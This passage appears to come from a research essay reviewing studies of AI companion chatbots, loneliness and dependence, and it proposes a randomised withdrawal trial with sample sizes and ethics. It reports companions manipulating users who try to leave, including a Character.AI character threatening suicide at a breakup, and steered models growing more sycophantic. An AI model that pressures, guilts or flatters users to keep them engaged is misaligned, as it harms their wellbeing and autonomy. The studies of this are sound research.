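Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed people for longer but had no group without a chatbot. They varied whether participants used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and what they talked about. Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialized slightly less. The researchers point out that holidays or the change of season could explain both changes.

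Comparisons between the randomly assigned versions are more reliable. People who had to discuss personal matters, such as what they were most grateful for, ended the month slightly lonelier than people who could choose any topic, after the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting. But they also scored lower on emotional dependence, so treating a high dependence score as a sign of harm would have misidentified the lonelier group in this comparison.

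Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialized less and scored higher on dependence. The researchers did not assign usage time, so people who were having a lonely month may have talked for longer. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, just above the five that the researchers required, and the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who talk to a companion all evening.

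### A follow-up of people who were free to stay

Guingrich and Graziano came closer to measuring a legacy effect, although that was not their aim. They asked one group to use Replika and another to play word games, each for at least ten minutes a day, and checked time-stamped screenshots. After 21 days, loneliness, social health and relationships with family and friends did not differ clearly between the 78 people who had finished the Replika programme and the 77 who had played word games.

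The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. By the usual standards, the difference that two groups of this size have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.45 SD

In Zhao's experiment, giving up ChatGPT for two weeks had an effect less than a quarter of that size, and this trial would almost certainly have missed an effect that small.

One difference was that, after one week and again after two, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than the word-game group did (about 1.95 against 1.5 on a five-point scale). By day 21 the difference was no longer clear. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the wish as a desire to connect with other people, but it is hard to say whether it was good for participants. It might have led them to call a friend, or it might mean that the conversations had left them feeling that something was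 missing.

Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered another survey. The researchers had not taken Replika away, but 51 of its 65 users had stopped using it when the trial ended. Of the 14 who continued, only six were still using it at the time of the survey. More of the word-game players, 40 of 65, had continued playing after the trial.

At the follow-up, 59 of the 65 people randomly assigned to Replika had stopped using it. Comparing all 65 with the 65 word-game players would have given a rough estimate of the legacy effect of three weeks with a companion. The six people still using Replika would have made the estimate slightly less accurate, but excluding them would have been a mistake because people who keep using a companion probably differ from those who lose interest.

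Guingrich and Graziano did not ask about loneliness again in the follow-up survey. They included social health, but their paper gives no result for it. They have put their data in a public repository, so another researcher may be able to compare the social health responses.

Withdrawing Replika at the end of this study would test the effect of losing a companion after very light use. Participants were paid to chat, and the researchers had asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which rules out many of the conversations that make people attached to a companion. Stopping when the payments end is very different from losing a companion because Soulmate closed.

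### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction a person can want something without liking it, as when a smoker craves cigarettes she no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues asked whether this also happens with AI designed to form a relationship with its user.

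The researchers needed to make the same chatbot seem more or less eager for a relationship. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it changes layer by layer until it produces a reply. They used thousands of paired replies, one warm and one cold, to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it at one of the model's middle layers makes the replies friendlier, with more humour, simulated emotion and talk about the AI's own "life", while subtracting it makes them formal and distant.

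A multiplier, λ, sets the strength of the steering. The researchers used five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. They steered the models instead of giving them instructions such as "be warm" because a participant can override written instructions during a conversation. In simulated conversations where users asked for a different manner halfway through, strongly steered models hardly changed, while models that relied on instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale.

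Steering also made the model more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as steering increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The trial therefore cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

In the main trial, British adults were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either their emotional lives or government policy, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. After each conversation, they rated it from 0 to 100.

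At the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions (those with λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. The warm versions then lost 0.17 points per session, while the cold ones gained 0.19. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to

11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4 points

Enjoyment of the warm chatbots fell by only about three points in a month. Slightly more than half of the narrowing between warm and cold chatbots came from people enjoying the cold ones more. An earlier study found a clearer decline. According to Guingrich and Graziano, 118 people who talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks became less socially attracted to it and confided in it less.

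The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged six points higher for the warm versions. It rose by about two points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warm ones. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by the AI.

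Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, which makes it harder to interpret. "Finished this week" meant a weekend's break on the first three Fridays but the end on the fourth, so participants may have been reacting to the coming loss rather than wanting the chatbot a little more each week. Sadness is also an indirect sign of wanting, since people can be sad that something is over without craving more of it.

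Measures other than that one question also support the idea of growing attachment. People who discussed their emotional lives relied on the AI more than those who discussed policy, and the difference grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Reliance here meant wishing they could consult the AI between sessions or having acted on its advice. After a month, participants who had used a warm version also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a cold one. These ratings are only intentions, however, and most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants stopped using Replika once they were free to.

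Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 rather than at the highest λ, and people liked the most effusive version less. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, below that peak.

In 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while separation distress rose, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, a difference of about four percentage points. They estimate one more for every 11 people given a warm chatbot and emotional topics instead of a cold chatbot and politics.

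These figures are not rates of dependence. The researchers sorted people by whether each measure went up or down, so a small change could count as much as a large one. Separation distress rose in 68% of all participants, partly because of the final week. Someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and who felt sorry on the last day could fit the pattern, even if they forgot about the chatbot within days.

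### A farewell, but no survey afterwards

At the end of their study, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would be shut down. Participants could say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately, for the same pay. Saying goodbye took extra time, so the choice tested attachment without relying on what people said about their feelings.

Some participants in both the month-long and single-session trials chose to say goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44% did, and the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had just met the chatbot. Those who said goodbye also reported far more separation distress than those who didn't (66 points versus 36). But many people said goodbye to the coldest version too, and 16% of them came away feeling more negative about it. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

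The month of use had no detectable benefit for participants' psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined several questionnaires into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) and another for social health (loneliness and contact with others). The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Intervals this narrow are compatible with only a very small effect. Participants felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but this advantage faded over the month.

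Both groups in that comparison had a chatbot, so it shows that a month with a warm chatbot did no more for people than a month with a cold one, but not whether either was better than no chatbot. To test that, the researchers compared monthlong users with people who had used the chatbot in just one session and answered a survey about a month later. The one-session group is a fair stand-in for N. People who had spent the month discussing policy had better emotional health than this group by 0.09 SD, while people who had spent it discussing their feelings did not differ from it.

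This is a rough estimate of K − N, because the month-long users still had the chatbot when they answered. It is less reliable than the comparison between warm and cold, because people were not randomly assigned between trials. If the estimate is right, a month of talking to an AI about one's feelings did no harm, but people could have spent the time better.

L is missing. The researchers followed up with people who had lost access after one session, but not with those who had lost it after four weeks. Another survey a month later would have shown whether the sadness on the last Friday had passed, and whether people who had grown fond of a warm chatbot were any worse off than the rest.

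### People who chose a companion for themselves

Trial participants talk to an AI because someone pays them to. Studies of established users include people who are much more attached, over much longer periods, but these people chose their companions instead of being assigned them.

Yuan and colleagues compared people who posted in a Replika forum with matched Reddit users who had never posted about AI assistants. In the year after their first forum post, the Replika group's share of Reddit posts that a classifier flagged as lonely was 63% higher than the matched group's, and the share flagged as suicidal was 38% higher. Such posts are rare, however. Compared with each group's earlier level, the Replika group's share rose by only about 0.4 percentage points more than the matched group's for lonely posts and 0.6 points more for suicidal ones.

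Part of the rise may come from where people were posting. The researchers say they collected each person's whole Reddit history, and every post in a Replika forum falls after the starting date by definition. In one such forum post, which they paraphrase, a person wrote that losing friends had made the loneliness hard to bear and asked whether Replika could help. Such a post counts as loneliness after Replika, although its author is explaining why they might try it.

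The date of a person's first forum post is also a poor guide to when they began using Replika. Someone who had used it happily for two years and first posted after a bad month would appear to have deteriorated when they started using it.

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly. Zhang and colleagues surveyed chatbot users in a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to Do and colleagues' summary, people with fewer friends and relatives around them were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and those who did had lower wellbeing. Because the study surveyed users only once, it cannot show which of these came first.

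In their later surveys of Character.AI users, conducted a year apart, Zhang and colleagues found that sustained involvement with chatbots predicts lower wellbeing, but this result depends mainly on involvement and wellbeing measured at the same survey. Once the analysis adjusted for wellbeing at the first survey, involvement at that survey did not clearly predict wellbeing a year later (−0.03, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.06). Involvement at the second survey did predict wellbeing at that survey, which was 0.08 SD lower for each additional SD of involvement.

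The researchers link the two surveys by multiplying. People who were one SD more involved at the start were 0.42 SD more involved a year later, so the estimated effect that runs through continued use is

0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03 SD

The first number describes a change over time. The second, the only one about wellbeing, compares two answers from the same questionnaire, so heavy use may have lowered people's wellbeing that year, or people having a bad year may have used chatbots heavily. Zhang and colleagues also estimated people's involvement at points between the surveys. The link with wellbeing was weaker for estimates closer to the first survey, which fits either explanation.

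Another difficulty is that their measure of involvement includes not only time spent and daily habits but also agreement with the statement that one would be sorry if chatbots were no longer available. The average was 5.0 out of 7 at the first survey and 4.5 at the second. A person can score as more involved because she expects to miss her companion, even if she uses it no more than others do.

The 108 people who had stopped using chatbots by the second survey would be the most interesting group because they were the only former users. The researchers gave them all an involvement score of zero and did not report their wellbeing separately. When the researchers excluded them, the link between involvement and low wellbeing strengthened from −0.08 to −0.12. Perhaps the former users were doing worse than the pattern among continuing users would suggest, but the change could also result from giving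 them all the same score.

The published averages also cannot show how users fared over the year. Average life satisfaction was 5.0 out of 7 among everyone who answered the first survey and 4.4 among those who answered the second. But 63% of the original participants did not return, and people with low wellbeing at the start were more likely to come back, so some of the apparent decline comes from the change in who answered.

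### What repeated surveys can establish

Measuring the same people several times can rule out some explanations. If people become lonely first and take up a companion later, the companion cannot have caused the original loneliness. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults four times over 12 months and found that weaker social connection predicted a later rise in chatbot use. Zhang and colleagues also count the study among those that associate companion use with greater loneliness. The two findings are compatible, since loneliness could lead people to a companion that then makes them lonelier.

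The order of events still does not establish a cause. Suppose a man's marriage begins to fail in March. He starts talking to a companion in April, moves out in May and is much lonelier in June. The failing marriage could explain both his companion use and his later loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely he was in March would not rule this out, because the worst of the breakup came later. The companion might even have kept him from becoming lonelier still.

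If a man's marriage breaks down between two surveys a year apart, a researcher may see only that he used a chatbot more and felt worse. More frequent surveys would help only if they recorded the separation. A researcher who asked about major life events each month could compare him with others whose marriages were failing but who had no companion.

Random assignment avoids this problem, which is a reason to trust the trials over the surveys when their results differ. But both results could be correct, because four weeks of ten-minute conversations might have no effect on people even if three years of nightly ones gradually weaken their friendships. No trial has lasted long enough to test this.

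### Why signs of dependence do not replace the loss

Most questionnaires given during companion use ask people about a separation that has not happened, so they may not identify who will do badly without their companion. The dependence scale that Fang and colleagues used, for example, covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it, but their participants had it available every day. If a questionnaire could identify the people at risk, researchers could warn them without withdrawing the companion.

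People do not always predict such feelings accurately. In the 15-minute experiment by De Freitas and his colleagues, participants first predicted how lonely and disconnected they would feel afterwards. Those who then talked to a chatbot had expected to score 44 but scored 34, while those who sat and did nothing had predicted their scores about right. No study has compared companion users' predictions about a loss with what happened to them, so nobody knows whether they would overestimate or underestimate its effects. Even an accurate prediction of distress would cover only the initial reaction, not how the person would fare once it had passed.

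Different signs of attachment do not always change together. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study in which people who used chatbots for emotional conversations became more attached to them, but not more dependent on them. A person might also score low on every scale of attachment and dependence and still be worse off after the companion is withdrawn. If she has let her friendships lapse without noticing, she may not feel she needs the companion until she looks for someone else to talk to.

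Interviews show how mixed one person's experience can be. Yuan and colleagues interviewed a young woman who said she used to rush into decisions until Replika told her to take her time, and that she had changed for the better. She also said she no longer saw the need for a circle of friends, because "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put human company first, but kept ending up in bed, chatting to Replika.

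If she lost Replika, she might keep the habit of thinking before she acts, a lasting benefit, but she would also have few friends to turn to. A dependence scale would probably give her a high score, but it could not show whether the habit or the lack of friends would matter more a year later. Yuan and colleagues call for long-term studies of people who go through an actual break with their companion.

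## Designing a withdrawal trial for companion users

Researchers can measure both the access effect and the legacy effect in one trial by randomly assigning participants twice, first before anyone has an AI companion and again when withdrawing some of the companions.

### Two rounds of random assignment

The researchers recruit adults who want an AI companion but have never had one. They give a companion to two thirds of them, chosen at random. Six months later, they take it away from half of those who received one, again chosen at random. Everyone then answers the same questionnaires for another six months.

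| Time | What the researchers do | What they measure in all three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Recruit people and obtain consent | Loneliness, mood and in-person contact, twice |
| Month 0 | Give two thirds a companion | Nothing new |
| Months 0 to 6 | Let people use it as much or as little as they like | The same outcomes monthly, and use of any companion |
| Two weeks before removal | Tell people whether they will keep it | The same outcomes, just before people hear the news |
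| Month 6 | Remove it from half of those who have it | Mood every day for two weeks, then weekly for six |
| Months 9 and 12 | Keep recording substitutes | Loneliness, mood, in-person contact and daily functioning |

The average scores at month 12 are K for people who kept the companion, L for people who lost it and N for people who never received one. K − L is the access effect and L − N is the legacy effect. Everyone wanted a companion, and random assignment determined who got one and who lost it, so selection cannot explain a difference between the groups.

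Some people will stop using the companion long before month six. Most of Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users stopped once they were free to, and about a quarter of the chatbot users Zhang and colleagues surveyed again after a year had also stopped. The researchers still have to follow these people and include them in stage two. Otherwise the group that loses the companion would contain only people who liked it enough to stay for six months, while the group without one would contain everybody, and the researchers would be measuring the legacy effect by comparing two different kinds of people.

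The access effect does not have this problem. Researchers can also calculate it for only the people still using the companion at month six, because these people are randomly assigned to keep or lose it.

Participants should be paid for answering questionnaires, not for chatting, and all groups should earn the same. Kirk and colleagues paid a fixed hourly wage with bonuses for completed weeks. Of the people who started their month-long trial, 91% reached the last session, and dropout did not differ between versions of the chatbot. Researchers should also run the companion themselves, as Kirk's team did, because a commercial one might change or disappear partway through the year.

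### A separate trial for established users

People who have talked to a companion for three years may react differently to losing it than people who received one six months ago, so they need a separate trial. That trial can estimate only the access effect, because nobody randomly assigned similar people to go without a companion from the start.

*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a withdrawal trial in which autistic children who already had a consumer robot called Qrobot at home were randomly assigned to keep it or have it removed for eight weeks. Forty children completed the trial, 19 with the robot and 21 without. *Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that the children who kept the robot ended up less anxious, but those who lost it scored higher on social motivation (37.2 against 30.2) and were better at recognizing emotions. Several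 parents said their child was disappointed at first and then settled down.

The robot therefore seems to have calmed the children while making them less inclined to seek out other people. But a gap of seven points is about 1.3 SD, which is very large for the removal of a toy. The parents who filled in the social motivation questionnaire knew whether the robot was gone. Some may also have spent more time with their child to make up for the loss, a possibility Meng and colleagues raise. The trial also included no children who had never had a Qrobot, so it cannot show whether the robot left its former users better or worse off than if they had never had one.

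### How long people should have the companion first

If an AI companion displaces friendships, it probably does so slowly, and a trial that withdrew the companion after a few weeks could miss the harm. Such a trial could also miss benefits that take time to develop, such as the confidence to join a club. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some signs of attachment were still growing after four weeks, which suggests that a month is too short.

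Longer use can also make losing the companion harder. Meng and colleagues admitted only children who had used Qrobot for three months or less, to reduce the risk that removal would harm a child who had come to depend on it. Six months for consenting adults is a compromise, and no study has established that it is the right length. A large trial could remove the companion from some people after one month and from others after six, to test whether the legacy effect grows with use.

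Even six months of use would not prove that people had become attached. In *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, Khan and Blagrove (2026) criticize researchers for inferring a bond from liking, trust or time spent with a machine. They ask for evidence that a person prefers a particular partner to an available alternative and that the partner's presence changes the person's emotional and bodily state. Attachment in the strict sense also requires that the person turn to the partner for comfort under stress and gain enough security from it to explore.

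A withdrawal trial could include a simple version of this test. Shortly before stage two, participants would do something mildly stressful, such as preparing a short speech, and then choose between their own companion and an equally capable but unfamiliar chatbot. If most of them had no preference, a mild reaction to the later removal would be weak evidence of how people react to losing a companion they love.

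### How to end access

A first trial should end access on one day, after a warning, and leave gradual endings for a later comparison. An abrupt ending resembles a shutdown and gives researchers a single date from which to track users' reactions. A gradual ending may be kinder, but it makes the start of the reaction hard to date, as tapering does with drugs. KQED reports that while Character.AI was phasing out open-ended chat for teenagers, it offered them lists of other forums and mental health resources. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose "sunset modes", in which the companion itself acknowledges that a change is coming, but they have not tested these modes.

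The only experiment on warning users before an AI companion ends is small. In *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 26 people interacted with a companion that either ended suddenly or gave advance notice. People who had notice felt less loss, and the difference was largest for sadness. Notice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in sense of loss that the rest of the analysis did not explain.

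An experiment with about 13 people per group has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 1.1 SD or larger, so a statistically significant estimate is likely to be too large. Kim and colleagues also report that notice helped strongly attached users more (1.55 SD) than others (0.81 SD). If they split the participants roughly in half, each figure comes from comparing six or seven people with six or seven others, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. The participants also lost a companion that researchers had just introduced, not one they had confided in for months.

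Researchers should still give participants notice, since doing so is considerate and takes little effort. The right length of notice is unknown. China's rules require companies to give notice before ending a service but set no minimum, so a trial that randomly gave some people two days and others a month would be immediately useful. Researchers should tell all participants on the same day whether they will keep the companion. If only one group received a message, the message itself could affect that group's mood.

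Researchers also have to decide how to handle substitutes. Blocking every companion would let them estimate the effect of having none, while removing one and leaving the others available would let them estimate the effect of one service shutting down. Zhao's team blocked AI websites in a browser for two weeks, but a companion trial would mostly need to block access on phones, and few people would accept that for six months. Blocking ChatGPT would also take away a practical tool.

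A workable compromise is to ask former users to avoid other companions for the first two months and to record any use of them for all six months. Researchers need the same records for people who never received a companion, since they wanted one and can easily download Replika.

### Companions that resist being left

Researchers should close the companion themselves instead of asking participants to stop using it, because some companions make leaving difficult. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. One woman told a possessive Character.AI companion that she wanted to break up, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew the companion was not real, but the reply frightened her enough to make her wary of trying another one. Another woman decided to delete Replika after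 an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision.

The suicide threat came from a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a book, so it may have reflected the script more than the company's design. Chen and Hiniker also saw only the excerpts that participants chose to share. But gentler pressure seems to be common. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of leading companion apps in which more than a third of replies to a user's goodbye were emotionally manipulative.

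A companion's pressure on users to stay makes voluntary quitting even harder to interpret. A person who still uses a companion after two years may be benefiting from it, or may have tried to leave and been talked out of it. Those who leave are partly the people who found the pressure easiest to resist, and they might have done well anyway. In a trial, the same pressure would keep some participants talking to a companion they had agreed to give up, and would probably work best on the most attached.

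If researchers run the companion, they can test its replies to goodbyes before the trial starts to make sure it doesn't discourage users from leaving. They can also ask participants who keep the companion whether they have tried to stop using it and failed. The answers would help distinguish people who stay because they want to from those who stay because leaving is unpleasant.

### How many people the trial needs

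The number of people depends mostly on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect. For a comparison of two equal groups,

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

where d is the effect in SDs. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding an effect of size d if it exists. For an effect of 0.3 SD, this comes to 15.68/0.09, or about 175 people. An effect a third as large needs nine times as many.

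| Effect to detect | People per group at the end | Recruits per group if 20% drop out | Recruits in all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 175 | 219 | about 660 |
| 0.2 SD | 392 | 490 | about 1,470 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 1,963 | about 5,900 |

Zhao and colleagues had lost 20% of their participants after two weeks, and a year-long trial would probably lose more. In the year-long survey by Zhang and colleagues, 63% did not return. At that rate, even the smallest trial in the table would need about 470 recruits per group.

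People who do not stick to their assignment raise the required sample size further. If half of the companion group has lost interest by month six, removing the companion changes nothing for them, and an access effect of 0.3 SD among the others shrinks to an average of 0.15 SD across the group. Detecting an effect of 0.15 SD takes about 700 people per group, compared with 175 for 0.3 SD.

Adjusting for loneliness scores from before the trial can reduce the number of people needed, because people who are lonely at the start tend to be lonely at the end, whichever group they are in. If the correlation between the two scores is r, the required number falls to (1 − r²) times the original. With r at 0.7, it falls from 1,570 people per group to about 800. Making the group that loses the companion about 1.4 times as large as each of the others also helps, because that group appears in both comparisons.

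A university could run a trial that detects an effect of 0.3 SD, since Kirk and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 people for a month of daily conversations. But giving up ChatGPT changed loneliness by only 0.10 SD, and a year-long trial that could detect an effect that small would probably need some funding from a company or government.

### When a trial can report "no legacy effect"

If former users and people who never had a companion end the year with similar scores, the companion may still have had a lasting effect that the trial was too small to detect. With 175 people per group, the 95% interval around an estimated difference of zero runs from −0.21 to 0.21 SD, which is compatible with a small lasting benefit, mild dependence, or neither.

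To support a claim of no effect, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is too small to matter. They choose a margin, for example 0.2 SD in either direction, and accept that the legacy effect is negligible only if the whole 90% interval lies inside it. (This amounts to two tests, one against each end of the margin, each with a 5% risk of error.)

With 175 people per group, the 90% interval extends 0.18 SD on either side of the estimate, so the estimate would have to be within about 0.02 SD of zero. Even if the companion truly had no legacy effect, the trial would reach that conclusion less than one time in five. For an 80% chance,

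n per group = 2(1.645 + 1.28)²/0.2² ≈ 430

With a margin of 0.1 SD, the number rises to about 1,710.

Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, a team that found an interval from −0.25 to 0.05 SD could set the margin at 0.3 SD and claim that the companion had done no lasting harm. The margin should be based on what matters to people, such as the smallest change in loneliness they notice in their own lives. Even with a margin of 0.2 SD, researchers would dismiss as negligible an effect twice as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

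Participants who ignore their assignment are also a bigger problem in an equivalence test than in an ordinary one. If many people never open the companion they were given, and many in the group without one download their own, the two groups will have similar companion use over the year and will get similar scores. Those scores could hide a real effect in an ordinary test, but in an equivalence test they could be mistaken for proof that there is no effect. The trial therefore has to show from usage records that the groups differed in their companion use.

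### Protecting the people who take part

Participants need to know from the beginning that they may lose the companion, when this could happen and how long it would last. Some may then hold back from becoming attached, which would make the trial less realistic. Hiding the possible loss would be worse, because it is the main risk they are agreeing to.

New users can agree at the start to have a companion for a fixed period, after which it ends for good. Established users had theirs before the trial, so they should get it back with its memory and conversations intact. This requires the company's cooperation, and the researchers should pay for any subscription during the break. Returning the companion makes the trial safer but less like a shutdown. Established users on a six-month break may spend it waiting instead of adjusting, like the Reddit users who kept trying to revive a companion they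 thought they could get back.

Before the trial, researchers should ask participants about suicidal thoughts, serious mental illness and whether they have anyone else to talk to. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn against taking away what may be someone's only source of support. Excluding everyone at risk would be simplest, but researchers would then learn nothing about the people for whom a withdrawal matters most. A first trial could exclude people in immediate danger and phone others at higher risk every week. If it went well, a later trial could admit more people at higher risk.

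Kirk and colleagues gave participants educational material every week, support resources at the end, and a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers. People pressed the button only for technical problems, and 93% said they enjoyed the study. But those precautions covered the time when people had the chatbot. In a withdrawal trial, most of the danger comes after the chatbot is taken away, so participants need a person they can reach at any hour and a crisis line that does not depend on the app.

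Anyone in serious distress should be able to get the companion back without losing payment. The researchers would still count that person in the group assigned to lose it. Restoring access makes the groups more alike and the effect of access harder to detect, but the number of people who needed the companion back is itself an important result. An independent committee should watch the scores as they come in and stop the trial if removal is doing serious harm.

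### Whether it is right to take a companion away on purpose

The objection to such a trial is that researchers would cause grief to measure it. Stage one makes this worse, because they would encourage an attachment and then break it. Consent does not fully answer the objection, since someone who agrees to give up a chatbot she has never used cannot know how she will feel about it six months later.

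The researchers can ask her again in July. If she refuses, she keeps the companion, and they still count her in the group assigned to lose it. Many refusals would weaken the trial, but they would also be evidence of how much people had come to value their companions.

Companies already take companions away from far more people than any trial would. The philosopher Lange argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that a relationship with a companion always includes a third party, the provider, which controls what the companion is. The provider can therefore change or end the relationship on its own. Users have often had little warning and no follow-up, and no company has published a comparison of how they fared with and without the companion.

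Companies withdraw companions badly, which does not entitle researchers to do the same, but it does change what people risk by joining a trial. An established user may lose her companion next year anyway, without support or a way to get it back, while a trial would offer her both. Researchers also don't know whether losing it would leave her worse off. The children who lost their robots became more interested in other people, and the people who gave up ChatGPT became slightly less lonely. Under similar uncertainty, doctors have run trials in which patients who were well and willing to try stopped taking antidepressants.

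These reasons seem strong enough to justify a trial with the safeguards above for consenting adults who are not in danger, but they do not justify one with teenagers or people who have nobody else.

Researchers could also run a trial in which nobody loses a companion earlier than planned. When a company has already decided to retire a companion, it could let a randomly chosen tenth of users keep it for three more months. Comparing them with the other users would estimate the access effect over that time. The company would have to keep its servers running a little longer, and the method would be unsuitable if the company was retiring the companion because it was dangerous.

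## Whether the outcome after withdrawal is a fair test of benefit

A two-stage trial would show how people fare with an AI companion (K), after losing one (L) and without ever having had one (N). People could agree on all three numbers and still disagree about whether the companion had been good for its users. Some will care most about what remains after the companion is gone, which is the legacy effect (L − N), while others will care more about how users fare while they have it, which is the total effect (K − N). In the invented case of a maintained benefit, the legacy effect is zero and the total effect is ten points.

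### What removal can expose

Dependent users may not notice any harm while they have the companion, because it can weaken abilities they don't need during that time. Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, imagines a teenager who never learns to notice when he is boring people, because his companion always seems captivated by what he says. He also imagines an adult who loses the knack of apologizing because her digital friend never pushes back. Both could truthfully say the year had gone well, and they would discover the problem only when they had to rely on people again.

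Sales figures have the same weakness. *Can we be friends with AI?* (Munn and Weijers, 2023) defends friendship with AI and treats continued payment for a chatbot as a good reason to think that users find it rewarding. That is probably right, but a subscriber who would be fine without her companion and one who has let all her friendships lapse will both renew. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that a company can profit from making its users more dependent, even when this leaves them worse off. If so, more people might renew because L is falling. By contrast, a product cannot get a good score after withdrawal by being hard to leave.

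### Glasses, insulin and loneliness

A product can help people even if the benefit ends when they stop using it. Glasses help a short-sighted man only while he wears them, and a person with type 1 diabetes becomes dangerously ill without insulin. If a benefit had to outlast the product, most treatments for chronic illness would fail the test.

This is a decisive objection to requiring every companion to have a positive legacy effect, but not to measuring that effect, since comparing K, L and N correctly classifies glasses as a maintained benefit.

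Critics of companions can reply that loneliness is unlike short sight. Bloom cites the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, who described loneliness as a biological signal like hunger or pain. It pushes people to text a friend or to try harder with the people they already know. Comfort from a companion might stop someone from repairing their social life, whereas glasses don't stop anyone from repairing their eyes. Muldoon and Parke call this "emotional maintenance that forestalls real repair". Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne (2026), in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, similarly expect users to lose social skills and the motivation to seek out other people.

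Researchers could test these critics' prediction. If companions prevent repair, similar people without one will be making friends in the meantime, so N will rise while L lags behind. The legacy effect should then be negative, and more negative the longer people have used a companion. If it is still close to zero after two years of use, the companion has comforted people while they used it without holding them back.

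The result probably depends on the user. Bloom makes an exception for people who cannot act on their loneliness, especially some elderly or cognitively impaired people, and he thinks their loneliness is needless suffering. Munn and Weijers give the example of someone who cannot leave home. If a housebound widower of 85 would have made no new friends anyway, a maintained benefit may be the most anyone could hope for. A woman of 25 who has just moved to a new city has more to lose from spending a year of comfortable evenings at home with an AI companion. Researchers should therefore report the legacy effect separately for people with many and with few opportunities to meet others.

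### Why losing a companion differs from never having one

In *Corporate responsibility for the termination of digital friends*, Munn and Weijers (2021) compare losing a chatbot to losing a loved one. In a later paper, they call the loss of such a friendship a significant harm because they believe the friendship was valuable.

Munn and Weijers define friendship as a relationship with a clear majority of rewarding interactions and good intentions on both sides. By that definition, people can mourn a relationship that was never a friendship, as the victim of a con artist might.

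Losing something can differ from never having had it, even after the grief has passed. Suppose a 70-year-old woman is still lonelier, five years after her husband's death, than similar women who never married. She is now worse off than if she had never married, which counts as dependence under the definition used here, but few people would conclude that she should have stayed single.

Her marriage may have led her to neglect her friends. Or she may have kept all her friends but find an evening alone emptier than her unmarried neighbour does, because she remembers having company. The neighbour has also had decades to arrange a life for one person. The legacy effect combines these three differences.

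Someone deciding whether to start using a companion needs to know about every lasting consequence, whatever its cause, as a defender of the test can point out. But the cause still matters when judging the product. If former users are lonelier because they have lost social skills, its designers have something to fix. If they merely find ordinary evenings dull because the companion was good company, the product may not be at fault. A negative legacy effect is evidence of dependence, but the relationship may still have been worth having.

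### Endings that users choose

A company ends access on its own schedule, perhaps before a user has gotten all she wanted from her companion. A ten-session course of therapy would look less useful than it is if researchers studied only patients whose clinic closed after the fourth session. Studies of shutdowns could likewise understate the lasting benefit of a companion that people would eventually have stopped needing.

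It is unclear how many people would outgrow an AI companion. Knox and colleagues list the lack of natural endpoints among the potentially harmful traits of AI companions, and cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account or leaving it idle. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. A user who feels responsible for a companion's feelings may stay long after it has stopped helping her.

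Knox and colleagues suggest designing companions that need less from the user over time, or whose story comes to an end. They point to the Tamagotchi, a 1990s virtual pet that sometimes grew up, found a partner and left, which gave its owner a happier ending than the pet's death. Researchers should judge a companion designed this way after its planned ending, because withdrawing it earlier would test only part of the design.

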